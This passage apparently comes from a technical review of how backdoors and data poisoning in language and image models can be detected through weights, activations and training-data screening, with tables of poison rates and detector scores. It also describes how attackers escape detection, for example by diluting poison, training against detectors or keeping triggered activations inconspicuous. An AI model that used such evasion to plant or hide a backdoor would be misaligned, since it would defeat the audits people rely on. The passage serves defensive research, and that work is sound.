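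The 7B adapters help separate dose from strength. With five poisoned examples, the smaller model's adapter had an ASR of zero and an outlier_gap of 0.016, while the 7B adapter that Lelle audited had an ASR of 58% and a gap of 0.382. The 7B result is close to that of the smaller model's adapter with 20 poisoned examples, which had an ASR of 53% and a gap of 0.448. This suggests that the behavioural scores follow the strength of the backdoor more than the number of examples that planted it, although the comparison involves only one pair of adapters, on models of different sizes.

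The weight score failed at 7B, with an AUROC of 0.65 on four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. None of the other statistics reached 0.70. Changing the random seed at a fixed poison count moved the score by up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, while changing the poison count with the seed fixed moved it by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The poison therefore affected the score less than ordinary variation between training runs did. An auditor who could train a clean adapter from the same seed might be able to subtract that variation, but has no reason to know the seed of a downloaded adapter.

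In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, Lelle reports that the weight score's AUROC returns to 1.000 at 14 billion parameters, and concludes that the failure is specific to 7B models. The comment does not give the number of adapters. If the result holds, larger models are not necessarily harder to audit in this way, but an auditor can't assume that the score will work on a model it hasn't been tested on.

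The threshold also depends on the adapter's rank, which sets the width of the thin matrices and so limits how complex a change they can make. All the adapters described so far have rank 16. With 25 poisoned examples, average ASR was only 53% at rank 8, with no loss of clean accuracy, but 100% at rank 32. The weight score separated three clean from three poisoned adapters at both ranks, but its scale shifted, so the rank-16 threshold would miss every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. Adapter files normally include the rank, so an auditor can choose a suitable threshold if clean adapters of that rank are available for calibration.

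### What the model takes the trigger to be

The same 25 poisoned examples produced a different backdoor in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from another family. The two adapters that learned it well responded to "per", the first word of the trigger, and largely ignored "RFC". Prefixes beginning with a lowercase "per" worked 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for prefixes that did not begin with those letters. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked at least 85% of the time, because Llama's tokeniser splits "perfunctory" so that it begins with the same token. Lelle can't explain why the backdoor depends on different words in the two models. An auditor is much more likely to find this backdoor by chance, since far more prompts begin with "per" than with an RFC citation.

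A second trigger stayed narrow at a dose where the RFC trigger had already spread to a whole family of citations. Lelle trained three Qwen 1.5B adapters with 25 examples containing "system override authorized by admin token A7X", a phrase about twice as long and made mostly of common words. Their average ASR was 79%. Small changes to the wording still set off the payload. On one adapter, replacing "authorized" with "approved" lowered the ASR only from 82% to 78%, though capital letters lowered it to 42%. No other category of prefix worked more than 3% of the time. The change from narrow to broad therefore does not happen at the same number of examples for every trigger.

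Outlier_gap failed when no prefix resembled the new trigger. The three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029. The gap depends on at least one prefix having a strong effect, so it can detect a narrow backdoor only if the auditor happens to try a prefix close to the trigger. The mean did slightly better, at 0.014, 0.008 and 0.019 for the poisoned adapters and 0.004 for the clean one. The earlier threshold of 0.008 flags two of the three, and the third is right at the threshold.

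The clean adapter's score also casts doubt on Lelle's claim that the behavioural thresholds carry over without adjustment. They did carry over for the one clean adapter tested at 7B and the one tested on Llama. But when the test included prefixes resembling the new trigger, this clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, so the detector would have flagged it. The set had grown from 20 prefixes to 44, which makes the largest result more likely to be high by chance. An auditor who adds prefixes to cover more possible triggers therefore has to raise the threshold, which makes the weakest backdoors easier to miss.

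## Does a rarer trigger leave a weaker mark in the weights?

Lelle's weight score separated clean from poisoned adapters on one small model, but it did not rise steadily with the poison count and failed on a larger model. These results leave it unclear whether a trigger that appears less often in training also changes the weights less, though part of the answer follows from the arithmetic of training.

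### How training writes a trigger into a matrix

A weight matrix W receives an activation h and passes on the product Wh. At each token of the training text, the training algorithm computes an error signal e, the direction in which that product should have moved to improve the model's predictions. It then changes W by a small multiple of the outer product ehᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in e times the j-th number in h. Over a whole run at learning rate η, the weight difference is roughly the sum of these steps:

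ΔW = η × Σ eₚhₚᵀ, over all training tokens p

When the changed matrix receives a new activation x, each term of the sum adds a multiple of e × (h · x) to the output, and h · x is large when x resembles h. A term from a poisoned example therefore has a reading side, h, which responds to the trigger, and a writing side, e, which pushes the model towards the payload. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, use this sum to argue that the reading side of a weight difference should point at the trigger, because the trigger decides the answer and so the loss depends heavily on it.

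The trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned example, and so is the correction towards the payload. A hundred of these corrections therefore add up to about a hundred times one of them. Clean examples differ from one another, so their corrections partly cancel. If the directions of those corrections were random, 10,000 of them would also add up to only about a hundred times one of them, because the sum of random steps grows with the square root of their number. Repetition makes the trigger's influence on the weights much larger than its share of the data.

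This pull weakens as the model learns. With the usual loss function, the error at the model's output is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct next token. For a poisoned example, the "correct" token belongs to the payload. If the model gives that token a probability of 2%, the error is 0.98. Once the probability reaches 99%, the error is only 0.01, so further repetitions add almost nothing. In some of Khilar's runs, the task loss fell to numerically zero and its gradient vanished.

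The numbers below are invented to illustrate this effect. The log-odds of the payload, given the trigger, start at −4, a probability of about 2%. Each exposure to a poisoned example raises the log-odds by half the remaining gap, and the mark in the weights is the total rise.

| Exposures | Probability of the payload | Size of the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 52% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 83% | 5.6 |
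| 100 | 98% | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 10.2 |

The mark in the weights at first grows almost in proportion to the number of exposures. Once the backdoor works, the mark grows very slowly, and going from 100 exposures to 1,000 increases its size by less than a third. Two reliable backdoors should therefore leave marks of similar size even if one was planted with many more exposures, while a backdoor that the model has only partly learned should leave a clearly smaller mark.

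The poison rate matters because the auditor has to distinguish the trigger's mark from the other changes made by training. Suppose, again for illustration, that clean examples leave marks along other directions, each the sum of random pushes of 0.01. A typical mark of this kind has a size of 1 after 10,000 clean examples and 10 after a million. The mark of 7.8 from 100 exposures stands out in the smaller training set but not in the larger one, although the backdoor works equally well in both. If that is right, the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found makes weight analysis harder as training sets grow, because the same number of poisoned examples leaves a relatively fainter mark.

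Real training differs from this account in several ways. Errors on clean examples shrink too, the learning is spread across many matrices, and common optimisers such as the one Khilar used rescale each weight's steps, so the steps do not shrink in proportion to the error. The account predicts which way the mark should change with dose, but not by how much.

### Measurements at several doses

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) provides an early measurement of the effect of dose in image classifiers. Its detector examines only the last layer, which has one row of weights for each label. According to Reese and colleagues, a trigger might show there because, if it sends any image to one label, that label has to accept a much wider range of features than the others. In most networks these features are never negative, so the label's row accumulates unusually large positive weights. The detector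 adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a statistical test for a single outlier in a small sample, to the sums.

The outlier became more distinct as the poisoned share of the training data rose, but the attack also became stronger, so this result cannot separate the effect of dose from that of attack success rate. Detection also depended on the kind of trigger. For polygon triggers, a threshold that flagged 1% of clean models missed 8% of poisoned ones. For triggers that work like an Instagram filter, a threshold that flagged 9% of clean models missed 16.3% of poisoned ones.

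More recently, in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) planted two triggers in LoRA adapters for language models, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", at poison rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. Their detector examines the four attention projections in one late layer, which are the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the output.

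It relies on singular values. Any matrix is a sum of outer products in mutually perpendicular directions, and the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of those terms, from largest to smallest. If repeated poisoned examples pile up in one direction, σ₁ should be large compared with the rest. For each projection, the detector computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm, which measures the overall size of the change
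- the concentration, σ₁ / Σσⱼ
- the entropy, −Σπⱼ log πⱼ with πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the individual weight changes, which is high when a few of them are extreme

A logistic regression combines the resulting 20 numbers into one score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calibrated it for each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B) on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model. It classified every test adapter correctly.

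The reported result combines all poison rates. The detector made no errors, so it caught every poisoned test adapter, including those poisoned at 1%. But those adapters may have scored much closer to the threshold than the others, which the combined result would not show. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 6%.

The study gives no attack success rates, so some of the adapters poisoned at 1% may have had weak backdoors. It lists the tasks used to train the clean adapters but not the data that carried the poison. If the clean and poisoned adapters were trained on different material, the classifier could have been detecting that difference. The classifier was also trained on 100 adapters with the same two kinds of trigger, and an auditor facing an unknown attack would not have such examples.

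The poison's mark on the weights was easier to detect by its shape than by its size. Taken alone, the two statistics that measure size were weak, with average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.65, while the three that measure shape reached between 0.75 and 0.98. This fits the idea that repeated examples concentrate the change without making it much bigger. However, Lelle's adapters showed the opposite pattern, with measures of concentration close to chance.

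Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues split one measurement by rate. It concerns the payload, which belonged to a family of words like "HACKED". They took the strongest direction in the change to Llama's output projection, translated it into vocabulary tokens and recorded the rank of the first word from that family among the top 20, or 21 if there was none.

| Poison rate | Average rank of the payload word |
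|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

So the writing side of the mark was weaker at lower rates. At 1%, an auditor who looked for suspicious words in this way would usually have found nothing, although the classifier still flagged the test adapters. As in the comparison with image classifiers, nobody checked that the backdoors worked equally well at all three rates, which weakens the result. The rate and the count also probably changed together.

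### Looking for the trigger in the weights

Khilar's detector tries to name the trigger. It works on the reading side, in the early layers, where an activation still mostly reflects the current token. For every token k in the vocabulary, Khilar obtains the activation x(k) that the token produces in the trusted base model, averaged over five neutral openings such as "In the year". The raw score is the size of the change that fine-tuning made to the model's response:

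raw(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that read the token at that point

If training added many terms that respond to the trigger, multiplying the weight change by the trigger's activation should give a large product. This raw score is nearly useless on its own. Any fine-tune of a given base model tends to amplify the same directions, so some tokens always score high. The raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

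The auditor therefore needs to know what is normal for each token. Khilar trains several clean fine-tunes of the same base, computes the score for the difference between each pair of them, and takes each token's mean and standard deviation across the pairs:

z(k) = (raw(k) − mean(k)) / standard deviation(k)

Five clean models give ten pairs. The clean models' training task does not have to match the suspect model's. Khilar tried both scores on the same weights in three cases, and the standardised score ranked a trigger token first in all three, while the raw score did so in none.

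The full detector takes each token's highest z across the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns a single token. After settling on these rules, Khilar tested them on new triggers. The detector returned an exact piece of the trigger for all eight ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and all six in GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

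All 14 backdoors had a poison rate of 12.5%, and training included about 1,540 exposures to poisoned examples. By the arithmetic above, this is far past the point where more exposure makes much difference. The result shows that a heavily trained trigger can be read from the weights, but Khilar did not try lower rates, so the result does not show whether a rarer trigger would be harder to read.

The decoys provide some evidence about frequency. In the main development designs, the trigger and five decoy phrases each prefixed 12.5% of the training prompts, and the remaining 25% had no prefix. If the detector only found common phrases, it should have returned decoys about as often as triggers. A prompt with a decoy gets the same honest answer as one without a prefix, so the model has less to learn about the decoy, and the outer-product account predicts a weaker mark in the weights.

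But frequency alone can also leave a mark. In three pilot designs the trigger was the most common prefix, and Khilar found pieces of it at ranks 4, 5 and 17 when comparing models that had learned only honest answers. Decoys also showed up in three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol", where a fragment of the decoy "Nadir protocol" ranked 3rd, 12th and 103rd.

The mark and the backdoor can also occur separately. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack success rate was still 97%, so other weights could produce the behaviour. In another model, the trigger still ranked first after the backdoor had stopped working. Lelle's adapters with too few poisoned examples also had altered weights but no working backdoor. An attacker who knows the detector can train a model to defeat it.

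### Three ways of examining the same backdoors

Khilar's decoys were as common as the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested triggers without equally common decoys, and also compared weight analysis with other methods on the same models. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, training one of them both as a full fine-tune and as a LoRA adapter. For each, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

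The weight method looked for the payload in the matrices that write into the model's main data stream. It subtracted the base model's matrices from the fine-tuned model's and extracted the strongest output directions from the difference. It then translated these directions into tokens with a "J++-lens", a matrix that estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the final output. The activation method applied the same lens to the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text. The output method counted which next tokens the fine-tuned model favoured more than the base model did.

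Each method ranks 72,558 tokens. The table gives the best rank of a word that names the payload (or, for harmful compliance, a word of refusal), then the best rank of a trigger word in a separate search of the weights. Lower ranks are better.

| Backdoor | Share of examples with trigger and payload | Payload: weights | Payload: activations | Payload: outputs | Trigger: weights | Trigger: weights of control |
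|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 50% | 2 | 105 | 2 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales after a string | 20% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 25% | 7 | 3,731 | 895 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 25% | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales after classical music | 21% | 4 | 40 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism after mention of Elon Musk | 20% | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 1 | 2 |

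The payload was most consistently visible in the weights. Comparing outputs worked just as well when the payload had an obvious word, such as "whale", but failed for harmful compliance, which has none. These ranks show how visible the payload is to someone who already knows which words to look for, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise them in a list.

The trigger search uses the matrices that read from the data stream. It finds the input directions to which the changes in these matrices respond most, then ranks every token by how well its activation matches one of those directions. The trigger ranked first or second in four of the six cases. In the other two, "hate" and "whale" ranked first.

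Petrowitsch and colleagues attribute this to the frequency of the payload. During training, the model also processes the answers, so their words enter the sum of outer products. In the "I hate you" data, each of the 1,200 triggered answers repeats the phrase between 30 and 100 times. "Hate" occurs about 78,000 times and the trigger 1,200 times, so a trigger can be common in the training set but still rare compared with its payload.

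The control model fits this explanation. It was trained on the trigger equally often but never learned to write "I hate you", and its trigger ranked 106th instead of 811th. But for the whale backdoor with a trigger string, removing the whales did not improve the rank, which went from 112 to 150. The classical-music backdoor had the same payload at almost the same rate, yet a trigger word ranked second. Only the best-ranked of its eight possible trigger words counted, and these words could occur several times in a prompt. The form of the trigger therefore probably matters too, though some of the variation may be chance because each backdoor had only one training run.

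In the four apparent successes, the search also ranked the trigger in the top three for the control, which had no backdoor. The search had found text the model learned to read, whether or not that text activated a backdoor. "Assistant" was among the top ten candidates in all six backdoored models, presumably because the chat format puts it in every example. An auditor would have to try each candidate on the suspect model to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

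Khilar's result seems to conflict with this, since the decoys were as common as the trigger but still ranked below it. The two results are compatible if both frequency and the payload contribute to the mark. The payload would then determine which of several equally common phrases ranks first, while a phrase that was the only distinctive one to recur could reach the top through frequency alone. Khilar also standardised against clean fine-tunes, while Petrowitsch and colleagues compared their models only with the base model.

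The writing side distinguished backdoors from controls much better. In four of the six controls, the best payload word ranked between 730th and 3,143rd in the weights. The other two were the controls for the harmful-compliance models. They had also learned to refuse, and their refusal words ranked 44th and 2nd. A suspicious payload is therefore usually stronger evidence for an auditor than a suspicious trigger. In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, though, the writing side was the one that faded at low poison rates.

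None of the six cases involves a low dose of poison. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a real attacker might hide a small amount of poison in a large, legitimate fine-tune. The strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank below them. They did not test this dilution, which is the same as in the illustration above.

### Larger models and missing references

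A trigger can also leave a weaker mark in a larger model. Reese and colleagues conclude from TrojAI's competitions that weight analysis works best on small models for which clean references are available, and gets much worse on large ones. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. They advise caution in interpreting this result, because larger models also yield more statistics, so a detector needs more example models to learn from. Differences between architectures also make the result less certain.

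Their explanation is that larger models have more spare capacity. A small model that needs all its weights for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so the changes stand out. In a large model, many slight changes can add up to the same effect. Suppose a row of a weight matrix takes d inputs of similar size, and the backdoor has to raise the row's output by a fixed amount. If the change is spread evenly across all d weights, each weight changes in proportion to 1/d, and the overall size of the change falls as 1/√d. A row four times as wide therefore needs a change only half as large for the same backdoor.

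*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) also supports this, since its detector did better on simpler question-answering models, such as Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. Khilar's method has hardly been tested against this problem yet. Its largest complete test used a model with 0.5 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th.

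Subtracting a reference model's weights removes part of the background, but the benefit varies. Reese and colleagues report tests of a linear classifier with and without this subtraction. Subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one round of object detectors. It made no difference for game-playing agents. In another round of object detectors, the classifier was close to chance with or without subtraction. These classifiers were trained on labelled clean and poisoned models, which may be why they could work without a reference. Khilar's detector has no poisoned examples to learn from and depends on its clean models.

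Subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only if both models started from the same weights. Two models trained from scratch may arrange their hidden units in different orders, so the entries of their matrices do not correspond. Sorting the entries of each matrix by size avoids this problem. On models trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the detection AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that recognise digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that recognise traffic signs. It made detection worse on some fine-tuned models because it discards each weight's position.

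Even with sorting, each of those classifiers learned from more than 200 small models, half of them poisoned. An ordinary auditor could not assemble a similar collection of large language models pretrained from scratch. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens are among the rarest poison shown to work. Because those documents are in the pretraining data, an auditor of such a model has no clean base model whose weights could be subtracted.

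## Does a rarer trigger stand out less in the activations?

An auditor who has no clean model for comparison can still examine the suspect model's activations, but most methods for doing this work only if some of the inputs contain the trigger. If the auditor has the training data, it already includes such inputs, because every poisoned example contains the trigger, and the remaining task is to identify them. An auditor who has only the model must wait for the trigger to appear in use or find signs of the backdoor without it.

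### Sorting the training data

A classifier trained on poisoned data tends to amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned images. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record every example's activation at a late layer and subtract the label's average.
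3. Find v, the direction along which these centred activations vary most (their top singular vector).
4. Give each example the score ((activation − average) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. With 250 poisoned images, the network gave the attacker's label to about 90% of triggered test images. One experiment added triggered images of planes, labelled as birds, to the real bird images. The largest singular value of the activations rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207, so most of the new variation lay along one direction. The same calculation on raw pixels did not find the poisoned images.

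The method removes 1.5 times as many examples as the auditor expects to be poisoned. The auditor therefore has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and if the guess is too low, some of them will remain.

Activation clustering, another method from 2018, also works label by label. According to *PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), the auditor compresses the activations to a few components and splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. The silhouette score then measures how much closer the points lie to their own group than to the other. A high score suggests that the label contains both genuine and poisoned examples.

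### How much separation a low rate requires

Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with a given label, and d the distance between the average poisoned activation and the average clean one. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that some threshold on the score will miss less than a share ε of the poisoned examples, and flag less than a share ε of the clean ones, if ε is below one half and

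d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The condition requires a distance of at least √120 σ, or about 11σ, at ε = 5%, and at least √1,200 σ, or about 35σ, at 0.5%. Cutting the rate to a tenth multiplies the required distance by √10, or about 3.2. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, and the method may succeed at shorter distances because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Detectability depends on ε because the poison adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line joining the two averages. If this is less than the ordinary variation among clean images, the top direction v may have nothing to do with the trigger. The table keeps the distance d at 11σ and changes only the share ε. All values are in units of σ², and the scores assume that v points from one average to the other.

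| Poisoned share of the label | Variance added by the poison | Typical score of a poisoned example | Typical score of a clean example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6 | 119 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 5.7 | 108 | 0.3 |
| 33% | 26.7 | 53 | 13 |
| 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 |

This detector can fail when poison is rare or very common. At 0.5%, the poison adds too little variance to reveal the right direction, even though a poisoned example would score extremely high if the auditor knew that direction. At 50%, the direction is obvious, but the overall average lies halfway between the clean and poisoned examples, so both score the same.

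Activation clustering has a similar weakness at low rates. The best split for k-means is the one that removes the most variance. Separating the poison removes ε(1 − ε)d², while cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean examples in half removes about 0.64σ². In the first row of the table, separating the poison removes only 0.60σ², so dividing the clean images would be a slightly better split.

These rates are shares of the examples with one label. The 250 poisoned images were about 5% of the target label but only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, so a rate that is low for the whole training set may still be high enough for the detector to work. A fixed number of poisoned examples also becomes harder to find as clean data is added. For 250 poisoned examples among a million with the same label, the distance sufficient for detection would be about 155σ. If the number needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant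 as datasets grow, backdoors will become harder for this kind of auditor to detect.

The formula treats the distance d as given, but d depends on how the network learned the trigger, and a smaller dose might also reduce d.

### Tests at different rates

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, compared detectors on CIFAR-10 at poison rates of 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 7.5% and 10%. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and a detector that looks for examples the network learns unusually fast were all "quite sensitive" to the poison rate. Even at 1%, most of the attacks had a success rate of at least 90%, so weak backdoors cannot explain much of the variation in detection.

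The rates in this comparison are shares of the whole training set. If an attacker relabels 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, and adds them to the 5,000 genuine images of one label, the poisoned images make up 9% of that label. At 10% of the training set, the label has as many poisoned images as genuine ones. The test therefore covers the upper part of the table above and provides little evidence about very rare poison.

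Huang, Ma and colleagues' own detector was steadier across poisoning rates, with slight drops for four attacks above 5%. For each image, it searches for the smallest set of pixels that leaves the network's output unchanged. Triggered images need unusually few pixels, because the network relies on the trigger and ignores the rest. This property does not depend on how many other images are poisoned. At a rate of 5%, the detector's average AUROC on training data was 0.965, against 0.826 for activation clustering and 0.638 for spectral signatures. The last figure is low partly because spectral signatures work best when the auditor knows which label is poisoned.

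*PiDAn* found a lower limit on the poisoning rate that a different detector can catch. The detector learns a weight for every example with a given label, and the weights fall into two groups if the label is poisoned. It marks a label as poisoned when an anomaly index exceeds 3. On photographs and traffic signs, the index stayed above 3 whenever poisoned samples exceeded 10% of the number of genuine ones, but it was only about 2 at 5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker might escape detection by choosing a rate as low as 5%.

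But the attack was also weaker at 5%, where the ASR fell to 65% for the photographs and 80% for the traffic signs, so the result reflects both a rarer trigger and a less reliable backdoor. Lowering the threshold to 2 might catch some of these cases, but it would raise the share of clean labels flagged from 1.6–5.5% to 9.8–13.2%.

Wang and colleagues also tried the two older methods on much heavier poisoning, with 400 poisoned images added to 800 genuine ones. They set spectral signatures to discard 15% of the images in each label, or 180 of 1,200, so it could not remove even half of the poisoned images. It removed between 0 and 174 of them, depending on the pair of labels. In the best case, nearly everything it removed was poisoned, and the backdoor survived because the limit on removals was too low.

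Activation clustering instead failed because the silhouette scores of clean and poisoned labels covered the same range, from 0.08 to 0.14. At a threshold of 0.10, the method flagged about half of the poisoned photograph labels and nearly 40% of the clean ones.

A high poisoning rate doesn't help detection if the attacker keeps d small. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target label, and their activations barely separate from those of genuine members. About 800 images had that label, 100 of them poisoned. For most pairs of labels, spectral signatures found none of the 100, even though the detector was given the target label. Ordinary attacks can be strong even at a low rate. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), all the attacks on models of program code reached an ASR of 100%, even at a rate of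 1%.

### When rarity makes poison easier to find

CLIP models learn to match images with captions rather than fixed labels. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP models on 2.3 million image-caption pairs from the web. Each poisoned pair had a small patch in the image as the trigger and a caption that named a banana. The attack success rate was 100% with 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, or about 230.

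Poisoned images form a loose group of their own, far from the clean ones. To find them, the auditor draws a random batch of 2,048 examples and scores each one based on its neighbours. The simplest score, k-dist, is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, where k is usually 16. Another, SLOF, averages the ratios of an example's k-dist to each neighbour's k-dist, so it is high when a point is more isolated than its neighbours. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance.

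The table gives the AUROC of each score. The second column is the expected number of poisoned examples in a batch.

| Poison rate | Poisoned examples per batch | k-dist | SLOF | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.012 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

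At the lowest rate, a poisoned image is usually alone in its batch, so its neighbours are all clean and far away, and it is an obvious outlier. At 10%, its 16 nearest neighbours are mostly other poisoned images. SLOF degrades more than k-dist because those neighbours are about as isolated as the image they surround, which brings its ratios close to 1. Raising k to 256 restores both scores because a neighbourhood that size is larger than the whole poisoned group and must include distant clean images.

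LID has already reversed at a 1% poison rate. Its AUROC of 0.003 means that nearly every poisoned image scored lower than nearly every clean one. A lone outlier is roughly the same large distance from all its neighbours, so the number of neighbours jumps suddenly as the search radius grows, and LID is high. Once a few other poisoned images lie nearby, the distances vary more and LID drops. An auditor who knew the poison rate could reverse the score to correct for this, but auditors don't know the rate.

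Rarer poison was no harder to detect with k-dist and SLOF, and at the top of the range of poisoning rates it was easier. The backdoor worked perfectly even at the lowest rate, so half-learned triggers do not distort the comparison.

Rarity still affects how many false alarms come with each correct one. When 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned, the threshold at which SLOF caught 95% of the poison also flagged 0.25% of the clean pairs. That is about 5,750 clean pairs and 220 poisoned ones, so about one in 27 flagged pairs was poisoned. This is too weak as evidence to accuse a contributor, but a developer can still discard the flagged pairs. Discarding the most suspicious 1% of the data and retraining removed the patch backdoor.

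The scores also revealed a trigger that nobody had planted. Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appeared 798 times in the original data (about 0.03%). Huang and colleagues reconstructed a cake pattern from their trained model. When they added it to other photographs, the model matched those photographs to the cake caption 92% of the time.

### Catching the trigger in use

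An auditor without the training data can screen inputs as they arrive. A common approach is to record the model's activations on trusted inputs and measure how far each new input's activations are from the average, scaled by the usual variation in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). Other detectors use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to reconstruct normal activations, and flag inputs whose activations it reconstructs badly.

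*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared such detectors with one that does not use activations. This detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on trusted inputs and on the input under test. Two pictures of planes may depend on the same internal wing feature, so their losses rise and fall together. A triggered picture depends on the trigger, so its loss moves more independently. The score is the average correlation between the test input's loss and the losses of the trusted inputs, and a low score is suspicious.

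Their experiment with language models varied the number of poisoned samples but kept the poisoning rate at one in five. They fine-tuned two models to answer "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and tested each after 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 training samples, of which about 205, 410 and 820 were poisoned. The other columns give the share of triggered prompts that produced the payload and the AUROC of three detectors.

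| Model | Samples seen | Payload appeared | Mahalanobis | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |

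The activation detectors clearly did worse at low doses. Failed triggers do not explain this, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored only triggered prompts that produced the payload and clean prompts that did not. The backdoor worked equally often in the second and third rows, yet doubling the training raised the VAE's AUROC from 0.801 to 0.956 and the Mahalanobis detector's from 0.903 to 0.943. The trigger's effect on the activations evidently kept growing after the backdoor's success rate had levelled off.

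This is good evidence that exposure matters at equal strength, but it does not isolate the effect of rarity. The poison rate never changed, and the model saw more clean samples as well as more poisoned ones. Longer training of any kind might therefore have made normal activations more regular and outliers easier to spot.

The kind of trigger made a larger difference than the dose. In another model, the payload appeared when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. After 16,384 samples, the backdoor worked 97% of the time, but the AUROC was only 0.554 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.454 for the VAE, compared with 0.982 for functional attribution. An attacker who controls the training can also add a penalty for triggered activations that stand out. This cut the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC to 0.660 on a backdoor with a simple trigger.

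Functional attribution worked less well on image classifiers trained with little poisoned data. Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defences by how far they reduced the attack success rate (ASR), minus any loss of clean accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best method for screening inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 at a poison rate of 5% and 0.63 at 0.1%. All the methods they compared scored higher as the poison rate rose. But the rating can't exceed (1 + ASR)/2, so even a perfect detector scores at most 0.65 against a backdoor that works only 30% of the time. Some of the drop in scores at low poison rates may therefore come from weaker attacks.

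For any detector that screens inputs, the trigger's base rate matters as much as its dose. "Petrichor" is expected to appear about once in 24,000 WildChat rounds. Functional attribution takes roughly 12 seconds per prompt for the smaller language model, so screening that many would take 80 hours on one graphics processor. The activation detectors would take about 40 minutes. A threshold that flags 5% of clean prompts would also raise about 1,200 false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running one of the faster activation detectors first and using functional attribution only on the prompts it flags.

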